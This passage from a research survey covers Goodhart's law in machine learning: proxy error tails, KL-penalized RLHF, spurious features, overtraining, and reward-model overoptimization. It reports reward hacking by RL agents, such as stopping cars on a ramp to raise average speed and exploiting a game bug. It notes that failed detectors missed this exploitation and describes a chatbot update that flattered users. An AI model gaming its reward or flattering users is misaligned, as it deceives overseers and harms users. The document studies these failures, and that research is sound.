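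Even this depends on the starting point. A factory with a randomly chosen mould might be making nails that are far too large, and a smaller mould would then increase the number of nails and improve their size. The post argues that real organizations have usually made all the easy improvements already. They are at a Pareto optimum, where no measure can improve unless another gets worse, so pushing on one measure must harm the others. Performance on the goal may still improve for a while if the factory was making too few nails, but eventually it falls.

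Two commenters illustrate this with a geometric example. The goal is x + y, but only x is measurable, and the point (x, y) must stay within the disc x² + y² ≤ 2. From a start at (0, 1), raising x increases the goal from 1 to 2, at which point (x, y) reaches the edge of the disc at (1, 1). After that, x can grow only if y shrinks, and the goal drops to 1.41 when x is as large as possible. This is a strong Goodhart effect, but the goal still ends above its starting value. From a start at (0.9, 1), already close to the optimum, the goal would start at 1.9 and end at 1.41.

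Another commenter objected that machine learning already had a plain example of Goodhart's law, because a network with far more parameters than data points would reach zero training error and "most likely totally bomb on unseen data". Experiments on double descent have shown that such networks often do well. The reply in the comments said that overfitting fits the general picture but that most of its remedies don't carry over to management problems, whereas Sohl-Dickstein's analogy depends on those remedies carrying over.

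### How the tail of the error decides the outcome

Maxwell's argument has a gap. Whether an extreme score indicates a good candidate depends on how common extreme errors are. If a good candidate has G = 1 and a bad one has G = 0, the good one needs an error of 5 to score 6, and the bad one needs an error of 6. The odds in favor of the good candidate depend on how much more likely an error of 5 is than an error of 6.

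If the error is normal with variance 1, those odds are about 12 to 1 at a score of 3 and 245 to 1 at a score of 6. An exponential density falls by the same factor with each additional unit, so if the error is exponential with mean 1, the odds are 2.7 to 1 at both scores. A power-law density falls by a factor that shrinks as the error grows. If the density of the error is proportional to x⁻³·⁵, the odds are 4.1 to 1 at a score of 3, 1.9 to 1 at 6 and 1.2 to 1 at 20. With power-law error, an extreme score therefore indicates an extreme error and gives hardly any information about G.

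*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves theorems about this dependence on the tail. In its simplest cases, G is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With this distribution, the table gives the average G of the selected candidates for three kinds of independent error, each with a standard deviation of 0.15. The correlation between M and G across all candidates is 0.89 in every column.

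| Candidates selected | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error (x⁻³·⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

At 10% the three proxies look much alike, and the power-law one is slightly ahead. The difference appears only under stronger selection. With exponential error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average goal stops changing once the threshold for M passes 1. If the mean error is 1/λ, the plateau is at

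1 + 1/(e^λ − 1) − 1/λ

Further selection is wasted but does no damage, which is a weak Goodhart effect.

With power-law error the effect is strong. The average goal rises, then falls, and in the limit returns to 0.5, the level without any selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain the fall by looking at candidates who have cleared a high threshold m. If the density of the error is proportional to x^−β, those with true value g have an average score of

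m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

which is lower for better candidates. When m is 10 and β is 3.5, worthless candidates who clear the threshold average 16.7, while the best ones average 16. A worthless candidate needs a larger error to get over the threshold, and with a power law, the larger the error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general rule for goals with an upper limit. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls, far out in the tail. As selection gets stronger, the expected goal approaches

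E[G e^(λG)] / E[e^(λG)]

If the error is normal, λ grows without limit, and the formula gives the highest possible G. If the error is exponential, λ is constant, and the formula gives the plateau. If the error has any tail heavier than exponential, λ falls to zero, and the formula gives the ordinary average of G.

The rule describes what happens as the number of candidates, n, grows without bound, and the effect may not appear until n is very large. In simulations that picked the highest-scoring of up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found that the goal value began to fall when the error's density fell roughly as x⁻³·⁵. When the density fell roughly as x⁻³¹, the goal value was still rising at n = 512, although it must eventually come back down. Selecting the best of n depends almost entirely on the top 1/n of scores, so improvement up to n = 512 doesn't guarantee improvement at n = 5,000.

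If the goal also has a heavy tail, as the value of research papers or start-up companies might, the outcome depends on whether the goal's tail or the error's is heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when both the goal and the error follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, M becomes an almost perfect measure of the goal among the top candidates. When the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, the correlation between M and the goal turns negative, but this can require very hard selection, about one candidate in four million in one of their examples.

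They also offer a rule of thumb for how selective to be. If ρ is the correlation between M and G before selection, the chooser should not select a smaller fraction than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, the rule then allows selecting the top 48% or so (El-Mhamdi and Hoang give 49%), and with 0.99 it allows the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are a useful warning against assuming that a correlation of 0.9 makes a proxy safe to optimize, but the rule is very rough. For the proxies in the table, it would allow nothing stricter than the top 52%. With power-law error, selecting the top 52% gives an average goal of 0.73, whereas selecting the top 10% gives 0.90. With normal error, there is no reason to limit selection.

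### A simulated second rise

The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the error is normally distributed, has a tail heavier than exponential and lighter than a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not analyze it mathematically, so they computed the expected goal for an error with a standard deviation of 0.25. As the threshold increased, the expected goal rose, fell and then rose again, to a higher level than before. They call this a "double descent" for the goal.

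Some results were noisy because the computer was approximating very small numbers, though a second calculation with G restricted to evenly spaced values gave similar curves. With a smaller error of 1/16, the goal never fell and only leveled off before rising again. With a larger error of 1/2, the pattern was more pronounced, but approximation errors limited the conclusions.

Even if a second rise occurred, it could not last. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if independent error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the expected goal approaches its unselected average as the threshold increases. Log-normal error with a bounded goal meets their conditions, and Gui and colleagues' rule gives the same limit.

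The second rise is probably a rounding error. For log-normal error of this width, the odds in favor of good candidates strengthen until the errors reach about 2.6, then weaken. Once the threshold for M passes about 3.6, which about one candidate in 170,000 reaches, every error large enough to clear it exceeds 2.6, so stricter selection can only lower the expected goal. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang's program calculated the chance of a large error by subtracting a number very close to one half from one half. When the true chance is below about 10⁻¹⁶, standard arithmetic returns exactly zero. Candidates with low G need larger errors, so their computed chances reach zero first, and the computed average of G climbs toward 1. Restricting G to evenly spaced values would not fix this.

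Even a real second rise would have a different cause from double descent in networks. In a network, the second descent over model size usually depends on implicit bias, which determines which of the perfect fits training reaches. In the simulation, the population of candidates is fixed and M has no maximum, so there is no interpolation threshold and no set of tied candidates to choose among. Whether the goal rises or falls depends only on how quickly the tail of the error thins out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open whether their approach can explain double descent in networks. To apply it, they would need to know how a trained network's parameters are distributed, and nobody has settled which distribution to use.

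### Heavy-tailed error and the KL penalty

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually try to limit the damage from reward errors by keeping the trained model close to its starting point. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy tail, some models get an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as desired.

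For example, suppose the chance that an answer from the starting model has an error above t is 1/t³. A trained model could give answers with errors above 1,000 once in every 100 times and otherwise behave as before. This adds at least 10 to its average reward, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15. If it instead gives answers with errors above one million once in every 100,000 times, the average reward still rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence drops to about 0.0003. If the error were normally distributed with variance 1, raising its average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

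Nearly all of the trained model's answers are the same as before, so their true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. However, they also prove that if the goal has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, weakening the penalty raises the expected goal indefinitely.

The theorem about heavy tails shows that such models exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, and performance on the goal might then improve too. They consider the bad outcome more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a set value, because the reward can then grow most easily through more extreme errors.

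A different penalty can close the loophole. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives a larger penalty for making a very rare answer much more common. For the two trained models in the example, one version of it is about 11.5 and 18.4, so the penalty rises from the first model to the second while the KL divergence falls. The paper's guarantees cover tails between exponential and power-law. They limit how far the reward can inflate but don't ensure that the goal improves.

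Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. The result for random strings of tokens was less clear. They then searched for strings with unusually high rewards, but returning the best string 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

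Experiments with reward models have measured overoptimization, even though light-tailed error that is independent of quality should not produce it. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of quality.

### Error that depends on the goal

If the error is independent of the goal, selecting on M can never push the expected goal below its unselected average, however heavy the tail. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets this as an exercise. A candidate with higher G is always at least as likely to clear the threshold, so clearing it can't be evidence of low G. This model therefore rules out Sohl-Dickstein's strong version of Goodhart's law, in which the goal ends up much worse than if nobody had optimized.

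Harder selection can hurt when bad candidates have more variable errors than good ones, even if the errors are normal and average zero in both groups. Suppose half the candidates have G = 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half have G = 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. A candidate that scores 2 is twice as likely to be good as bad. A candidate that scores 4 is about 6 times as likely to be bad as good, and one that scores 6 is about 1,500 times as likely to be bad.

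Gui and colleagues prove that with normal error of this type, as selection gets stronger, the selected candidate's G approaches whichever value has the most variable error. In their simulations, G ranged from −1.73 to 1.73. In four of the six settings where worse candidates had noisier errors, the selected candidate's G had begun to fall by the time there were 512 candidates to choose from. The largest drop was 1.94, which left G lower than random choice would have. In one failing setting, the proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 83%, so it would have looked fairly good on an ordinary check. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for problems with right and wrong answers.

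Maxwell had anticipated this problem, writing that "constant unrelated noise" is an important assumption. A learned proxy is likely to be noisier on inputs unlike its training data, so strong selection might pick such inputs mainly for their noise.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that, in the worst case, the expected goal falls without limit as selection gets stronger, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of G. In their construction, G is negative and the error follows a power law whose tail is slightly heavier for worse values of G. The decline is extremely slow, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the threshold. Reaching an expected goal of about −10 would take a threshold of around 10⁴³, so the construction proves that unlimited decline is possible but is little evidence about practical risk.

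Harder selection can start to hurt much sooner if the proxy happens to overrate one rare kind of bad candidate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs.

| Output | Probability | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare "hack" | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

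A single random output has an expected acceptability of 0.74. Choosing the best of four by proxy reward raises it to 0.84, because the choice is usually between good and mediocre outputs. With 19 candidates, expected acceptability is slightly lower than for a random output, and with 100 it falls to 0.47, because the candidates usually include at least one hack. All the rewards are between 0 and 1, so heavy tails don't cause the decline.

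Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. They start with a goal and an error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When M exceeds a high threshold m, the expected goal is approximately

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With equal variances and no covariance, this is m/2, as in the best-of-n example. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes the fraction positive, so the goal grows without limit. Without that assumption the fraction could be negative, but then M would be negatively correlated with G from the start, and nobody would choose it as a proxy.

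They conclude that with light tails, dependence does not change the type of Goodhart effect. That is true for jointly normal variables, because the spread of the error is then the same at every level of the goal, but Gui and colleagues' result shows that it fails for some other light-tailed errors.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when the goal G is smaller. G averages 1 before selection. In one version, about one candidate in 900 clears the threshold, and G averages about 0.001 among those that do. Unlike with independent error, G falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a huge error then depends even more on G being close to zero. But this error is not purely random, since it is larger on average for bad candidates.

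Selection is also an incomplete model of optimization. Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a collaborator tested this with small neural networks and described the results in a reply to Garrabrant's post. One network served as the true goal, and another learned to imitate it from 50 points. They compared randomly sampled inputs with inputs that gradient descent had adjusted to raise the proxy score. At the same proxy score, the adjusted inputs had lower true values. When they instead trained the proxy to match the slope of the goal at those points, the adjusted inputs had higher true values than the random ones. The experiment was very small, but it shows that inputs with the same proxy score can have different true values depending on whether they were found by gradient descent or by sampling.

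### What "benign", "strong" and "catastrophic" mean

Majka and El-Mhamdi call a Goodhart effect benign when the correlation between M and G disappears among the selected candidates but G still rises to its maximum. The best-of-n example with normal error is benign in this sense. Related work also uses "benign", "strong" and "catastrophic" in other senses.

| Term | Used by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
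| Benign overfitting | Bartlett and colleagues | The cost of fitting noise vanishes as the amount of data grows |
| Benign Goodhart | Majka and El-Mhamdi | M stops tracking G among the selected, but G reaches its maximum |
| Benign Goodhart | *Take Goodhart Seriously* | The goal has a heavier tail than the error, so optimization stays useful |
| Strong Goodhart | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | M and G become negatively correlated among the selected |
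| Strong Goodhart | Majka and El-Mhamdi | The goal falls to its minimum |
| Catastrophic Goodhart | Kwa and colleagues | The goal returns to its unoptimized level |
| Catastrophic overfitting | Mallinar and colleagues | Test error becomes infinite, or as bad as guessing |

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimizing general-purpose AI, uses "benign" for a case that Majka and El-Mhamdi classify as having no Goodhart effect. When the goal is bounded and the proxy's error is independent and follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect strong, and Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's formal definition, it is only weak, because the goal never approaches its minimum.

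With a benign Goodhart effect, selecting harder always raises the goal, whereas selecting harder among models that overfit benignly achieves nothing because their training scores are tied. The two also have different conditions, and a proxy can meet either without meeting the other. Benign overfitting in linear regression depends on weak directions in the data, while a benign Goodhart effect requires light-tailed errors whose spread is no larger for bad candidates than for good ones.

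## Systematic error in a proxy and the effect of larger models

Random errors let a bad candidate score well by luck, but a proxy can also be wrong in the same way every time. To separate the two problems, we can compare the proxy measured on n examples with the value it would have given unlimited data:

discrepancy = (proxy on n examples − proxy with unlimited data) + (proxy with unlimited data − goal)

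The bracket that contains n is the estimation error, and the other is the misspecification.

### Mistakes that neighbors can and cannot outvote

Suppose a program classifies a new photograph as a cat or a dog by a majority vote among the labels of the 25 most similar training photographs, and 10% of the training labels have been flipped at random. With enough training photographs, those 25 nearly always show the same animal as the new one. The vote is then wrong only if at least 13 of their labels are flipped, which happens about once in six million votes.

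Another clerk makes no random mistakes but believes that fluffy white dogs are cats, and 10% of the photographs show such dogs. The nearest neighbors of a new photograph of a fluffy white dog are other photographs of fluffy white dogs, all labeled "cat", so the vote is unanimous and wrong. Adding more photographs labeled by this clerk only adds more neighbors with the same wrong label.

| Training labels | Accuracy on new photos, by the clerk's labels | True accuracy |
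|---|---|---|
| 10% flipped at random | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Wrong for every white dog | Almost 100% | 90% |

Held-out labels from the same clerk make the worse program look better.

The results on harmless interpolation apply to the careless clerk. The benign overfitting theorem assumes that errors in the training answers average zero for every input, and it measures test error against the rule behind those answers. The mistaken clerk's rule labels white dogs as cats, so a benign interpolator would converge on that mistake. Extra capacity could even do harm. A small model that uses only face shape might label white dogs correctly because it can't represent the clerk's exception, while a larger model could learn it perfectly.

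### Rare groups and spurious features

Large models can also go wrong when every label is correct. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies this using two image datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from other colors, and blond men are rare. Waterbirds puts photographed birds on new backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. Gender and background are spurious features, meaning they predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with what makes it correct.

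The label and the spurious feature together divide each dataset into four groups. The goal is a low worst-group error, which is the highest error rate among the four. In the large models, the worst groups were blond men and waterbirds on land.

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a rare group hardly affects it. Sagawa and colleagues mostly used reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that all four groups count equally. They increased capacity on CelebA by widening the network and on Waterbirds by adding random features on top of a fixed, pretrained network.

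| Training | CelebA, worst-group error | Waterbirds, worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted, small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Reweighted, large model | Over 60% | 42.4% at best |
| Ordinary, any size | Over 50% | About 44% |

The large reweighted models had zero training error in every group and lower average test error than the small models. An engineer who checked only the average would have seen the usual benefit of overparameterization.

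Sagawa and colleagues explain the harm by counting how many examples a model has to memorize. One of their simulations has 3,000 training examples. The spurious feature is almost free of noise but disagrees with the label in 10% of cases, so a rule based on it has to memorize 300 examples. The core feature, which depends on the label itself, is noisier. At the noise level they chose, it points to the wrong label about 16% of the time, so a rule based on it has to memorize at least about 480. Each memorized example makes the weights larger. Since training favors small weights, a model large enough for either rule uses the spurious feature.

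A small model can't memorize 300 examples. Reweighting makes those examples together count as much as the other 2,700, so the small model does best by relying on the core feature. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size, a model relying on the spurious feature would have had to memorize 1,500 examples, and large models then had a lower worst-group error than small ones.

Reweighting can't correct a large linear classifier that fits every example, because gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin boundary whatever positive weights the examples have. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, when the data are very imbalanced and the spurious feature has almost no noise, a sufficiently overparameterized linear classifier gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong, while a small reweighted one gets less than a quarter wrong.

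This harm is hard to classify as either kind of error. If the model stayed the same size while the data grew, it would eventually lack the capacity to memorize the rare group, so the harm looks like estimation error. But if the model grows along with the data and the rare group's share stays at 10%, the spurious rule always requires less memorization, and the harm remains.

Throwing away data worked better than reweighting it. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, about the same average error as the small reweighted network. Strong regularization also helped large reweighted models but raised their average error somewhat.

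### Why ordinary training showed no harm from size

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They trained image classifiers and BERT, an early language model, in many sizes on Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI, a language dataset. Larger models never had noticeably higher worst-group error. Among networks pretrained on other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, going from an 18-layer to a 152-layer ResNet reduced worst-group error by about 18%. For networks trained from scratch, size made no noticeable difference.

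The two studies are compatible because Pham and colleagues used ordinary training. Without reweighting, training does little to stop small models from relying on the spurious feature, so their worst-group error is already high. Sagawa and colleagues had also found this. In their study, extra capacity eliminated the benefit of reweighting. On Waterbirds, the large reweighted models did about as well as models trained without any correction.

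The studies also differ in how they added capacity. Random features on top of a fixed network provide no new information about the bird, and when Pham and colleagues repeated that experiment, worst-group error stayed near 50% for large models. A larger pretrained network, by contrast, probably provides better features. A less noisy core feature would leave fewer than 480 examples to memorize, which could lead the model to learn the right rule.

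Pham and colleagues therefore recommend larger pretrained models for engineers who don't know which examples belong to which group. When the groups are known, they recommend training directly on the worst group's loss, which generally did better than ordinary training.

### Agents that score higher and do worse

Rewards can contain spurious parts too. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* writes a misspecified reward as

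r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the true acceptability of an answer, s is some irrelevant feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.8, an answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.74, while a worse answer with q = 0.7 and s = 1 gets 0.76. Measuring r more precisely would not change their order.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when more capable agents optimize rewards with known faults. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a reward, in four simulated environments. For each environment, they defined a true reward and one or more faulty proxies, trained agents on the proxies, and varied the agents' number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

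| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward as models grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Sudden fall |
| COVID policy | Penalizes health costs too little | No fall |
| COVID policy | Ignores political cost | Sudden fall |
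| Riverraid (video game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No fall |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk instead of total cost | Fall, but not sudden |

The agent in the speed example controls some of the cars joining a highway. Small networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other cars. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Stopping gives a higher average speed than merging. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 30 meters per second and one more car is about to merge. If it merges, all 21 cars slow to 27. If it stops instead, the average over the 21 cars is 28.6. But the average commute gets much longer because someone is stuck on the ramp.

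Double descent doesn't help here, because the problem doesn't come from fitting noise. Stopping the car really does score higher on the proxy than merging, and it would still score higher in new simulated traffic, so there is no reason to expect a still larger network to go back to merging.

Pan and colleagues varied training time and the precision of the agent's actions as well as capacity. In Riverraid, the proxy that undervalued smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Greater capacity and longer training can therefore have different effects even with the same proxy. In traffic, finer control over the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.

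More capable agents did not always do worse. In Riverraid, the shooting penalty encouraged a "pacifist run", and larger networks survived longer under it, so they scored more game points, the true reward. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while simulated time continued. Since Pan and colleagues designed the proxies themselves, their five failures in nine are weak evidence of how often proxies fail in general.

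In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward had a clear positive correlation, even for agents that were exploiting the proxy. The correlation fell during training but was still high at the end. It was negative only for the proxy that replaced commute time with speed. A developer who checked the correlation would therefore have missed most of the failures. Automatic detectors that compared each agent's behavior with that of a trusted smaller one were unreliable too. On at least one of the five tasks, every detector did little better than random guessing, or did worse.

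### Goals that the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that this kind of harm is inevitable under certain conditions. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, but the agent's reward covers only some of them. Under the paper's conditions, optimizing any fixed reward of this kind eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off, whatever the starting point.

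A small example shows the role of the assumptions. Two attributes, x and y, share one unit of resources, and the reward counts only x. At the start, each has 0.2 and the remaining 0.6 is idle. The agent first uses up the idle resources and then takes from y. The table gives the values of two possible goals during this process, using natural logarithms.

| x | y | Goal: log x + log y | Goal: √x + √y |
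|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −3.22 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.83 | 1.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −4.62 | 1.09 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 1.01 |

Both goals improve while there are idle resources and then get worse, which is a strong Goodhart effect. The logarithmic goal falls without limit, as it might if y were breathable air. The square-root goal never drops below 1, so the person still ends up better off than at the start.

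The conclusion that a person ends up "arbitrarily worse off" requires that losing the omitted attribute can do unlimited damage. It also requires a resource limit, because an agent that could raise the rewarded attribute without reducing the omitted one would do no harm. The theorem covers only a fixed reward, so it doesn't apply if the person keeps revising it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can benefit from the agent when the assumptions are relaxed.

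Karwowski and colleagues explain the turning point geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They represent an agent's behavior as a point that records how often it takes each action in each situation. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces. Each reward is a direction in this space, and the agent earns more of it by moving at less than 90° to that direction. Suppose the proxy and the true reward point 45° apart. While the agent can move straight along the proxy's direction, both rewards rise. When it reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along the face. If it then moves at 30° to the proxy's direction and 75° to the true one, both rewards still rise. If those angles are 60° and 105°, the proxy keeps rising but the true reward falls.

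This picture leads to a rule for when to stop training. If the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop once the agent's path has turned more than 90° − θ from the proxy's direction. Until then, the true reward can't fall, whatever its direction within that angle. Unlike ordinary early stopping, which needs held-out examples of the goal, this rule needs only θ, but it is unclear how a developer would find θ for a goal that nobody can measure.

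The rule prevented any fall in the true reward in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it is designed for the worst case. In the example, the true reward could also lie on the other side of the proxy, and the 60° turn would then have brought the agent to within 15° of the right direction.

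### A correlation of 0.8 and a terrible winner

Misspecification can also ruin a selection among finished candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, whose theorems about the tail of the error mostly assume independence from the goal, also simulated a case in which the error comes from a wrong belief about users. An algorithm recommends content to a user for 100 rounds. Each piece of content is a number, and the user is happiest when it matches their current preference, which is

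(aθ + the sum of all content so far) / (a + t)

after t rounds. Here θ is the user's original taste, set to 0.2, and a measures resistance to habit. The user says whether the content should have been higher or lower, and the algorithm adjusts it by ω/t, where ω is the algorithm's only setting.

The measure sets a to 50, but the real value is 5, so users become attached to past content much more easily than the designers think. After ten rounds, a user's original taste still has a weight of 83% under the measure, but its real weight is only 33%.

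El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 values of ω at random. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8.

| Algorithm | ω | Score on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Best by the goal | 0.31 | 56,539 |
| Best by the measure | 0.19 | 986 |

The algorithm with the highest measured score, 61,099, achieved less than 2% of what was possible on the goal. Small mismatches have large effects because a perfect match in one round adds 100,000 to the simulation's satisfaction score, while a miss of 0.1 adds only about 100. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the discrepancy had a heavy tail.

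The high correlation probably reflects how widely they drew ω. The middle 95% of draws runs from about 0.003 to 360, and most of those settings would be hopeless for any user. A measure can achieve a high correlation just by separating hopeless settings from plausible ones, even if it ranks the plausible ones badly. They report no average for the goal, so it isn't clear whether 986 is worse than a random choice. They describe the example as suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real recommender systems.

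### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuned models

Language model developers usually rely on a proxy of this kind. They judge a pretrained model by how well it predicts text or answers benchmark questions, but most users get the model only after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of the open one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining. The pretrained model kept improving as its training text grew from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a version trained on half as much text.

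They call this catastrophic overtraining. The pretrained model was still getting better at tasks outside its training data, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense. But its scores didn't measure how easily later changes to its parameters could damage it. When Springer and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of small models, those with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict text.

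They also analyze a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ², but it also gives later noise something new to disturb. If the noise has variance γ² and the network has d dimensions, the loss after the noise changes by at least

(2dγ² − σ)σ

When a feature's strength σ is less than 2dγ², learning it raises the disturbed network's loss. For example, if 2dγ² = 0.5, learning a feature of strength 0.1 raises the loss by at least 0.04.

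Later work largely confirms that models become more fragile, but it disagrees about the cause. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage from fine-tuning as

½ × (distance the parameters move)² × curvature

where curvature measures how steeply the pretraining loss rises in the direction of the move. In models with 20 million to 150 million parameters, they again found that standard training made models more sensitive as the number of tokens grew. A training method that seeks flat regions of the loss reduced the damage from fine-tuning on computer code by 80%. This is not fully independent confirmation, because the two studies share several authors.

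In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute the problem mostly to the learning rate, the size of each training step, which developers usually reduce toward the end of pretraining. Smaller steps let training settle into sharper regions, where the curvature is higher. In SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, the damage from fine-tuning increased suddenly when its developers began to lower the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. The learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all of their small models and still found that longer pretraining made them more fragile.

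Smaller fine-tuning steps preserve more of a model's abilities, but Springer and colleagues found that they can also limit how well it learns the new task. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues reduced the damage from fine-tuning by switching gradually from pretraining data to instruction data, or by mixing in some pretraining data throughout.

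Nobody has found a fixed amount of pretraining beyond which models get worse. *EvoLM* (2025) trained models with up to four billion parameters and found that the benefits of more pretraining, measured after fine-tuning, leveled off at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. Performance on some tasks may have declined. OLMo-1B began to decline only at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in models with seven billion parameters, but their test stopped at 3 trillion tokens, only about 430 per parameter, which may have been too early to see one.

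*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that pretraining scores can mislead developers. The researchers pretrained models with one billion and eight billion parameters, either lowering the learning rate on one of several standard schedules or keeping it constant after a brief warm-up. At eight billion parameters, the constant rate gave a worse validation loss than any standard schedule, and its benchmark average was 0.8 points below the best of them. After fine-tuning, it was 1.1 points ahead of the best standard schedule, so a developer who chose a schedule by its pretraining score would have rejected the one that gave the best final model.

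## Optimizing language models against reward signals

In some large image classifiers, test error starts to rise during training and later comes back down. The equivalent for a chatbot would be human approval that falls as the reward model's score climbs, then recovers as the score climbs further. Commercial products provide little evidence about this, because developers who notice a decline go back to an earlier version instead of training further. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its chatbot model GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert recounts that training had used a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the new version had scored better on benchmarks and trial users had preferred it.

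### A gold model in place of people

Tracing the whole curve takes a very large number of accurate measurements of the goal, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, and defined the goal as this "gold" model's score. They collected 100,000 comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, always labeling the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. A tenth of the comparisons were held back for testing, and the rest were used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores, setting the unoptimized model's average gold score to zero.

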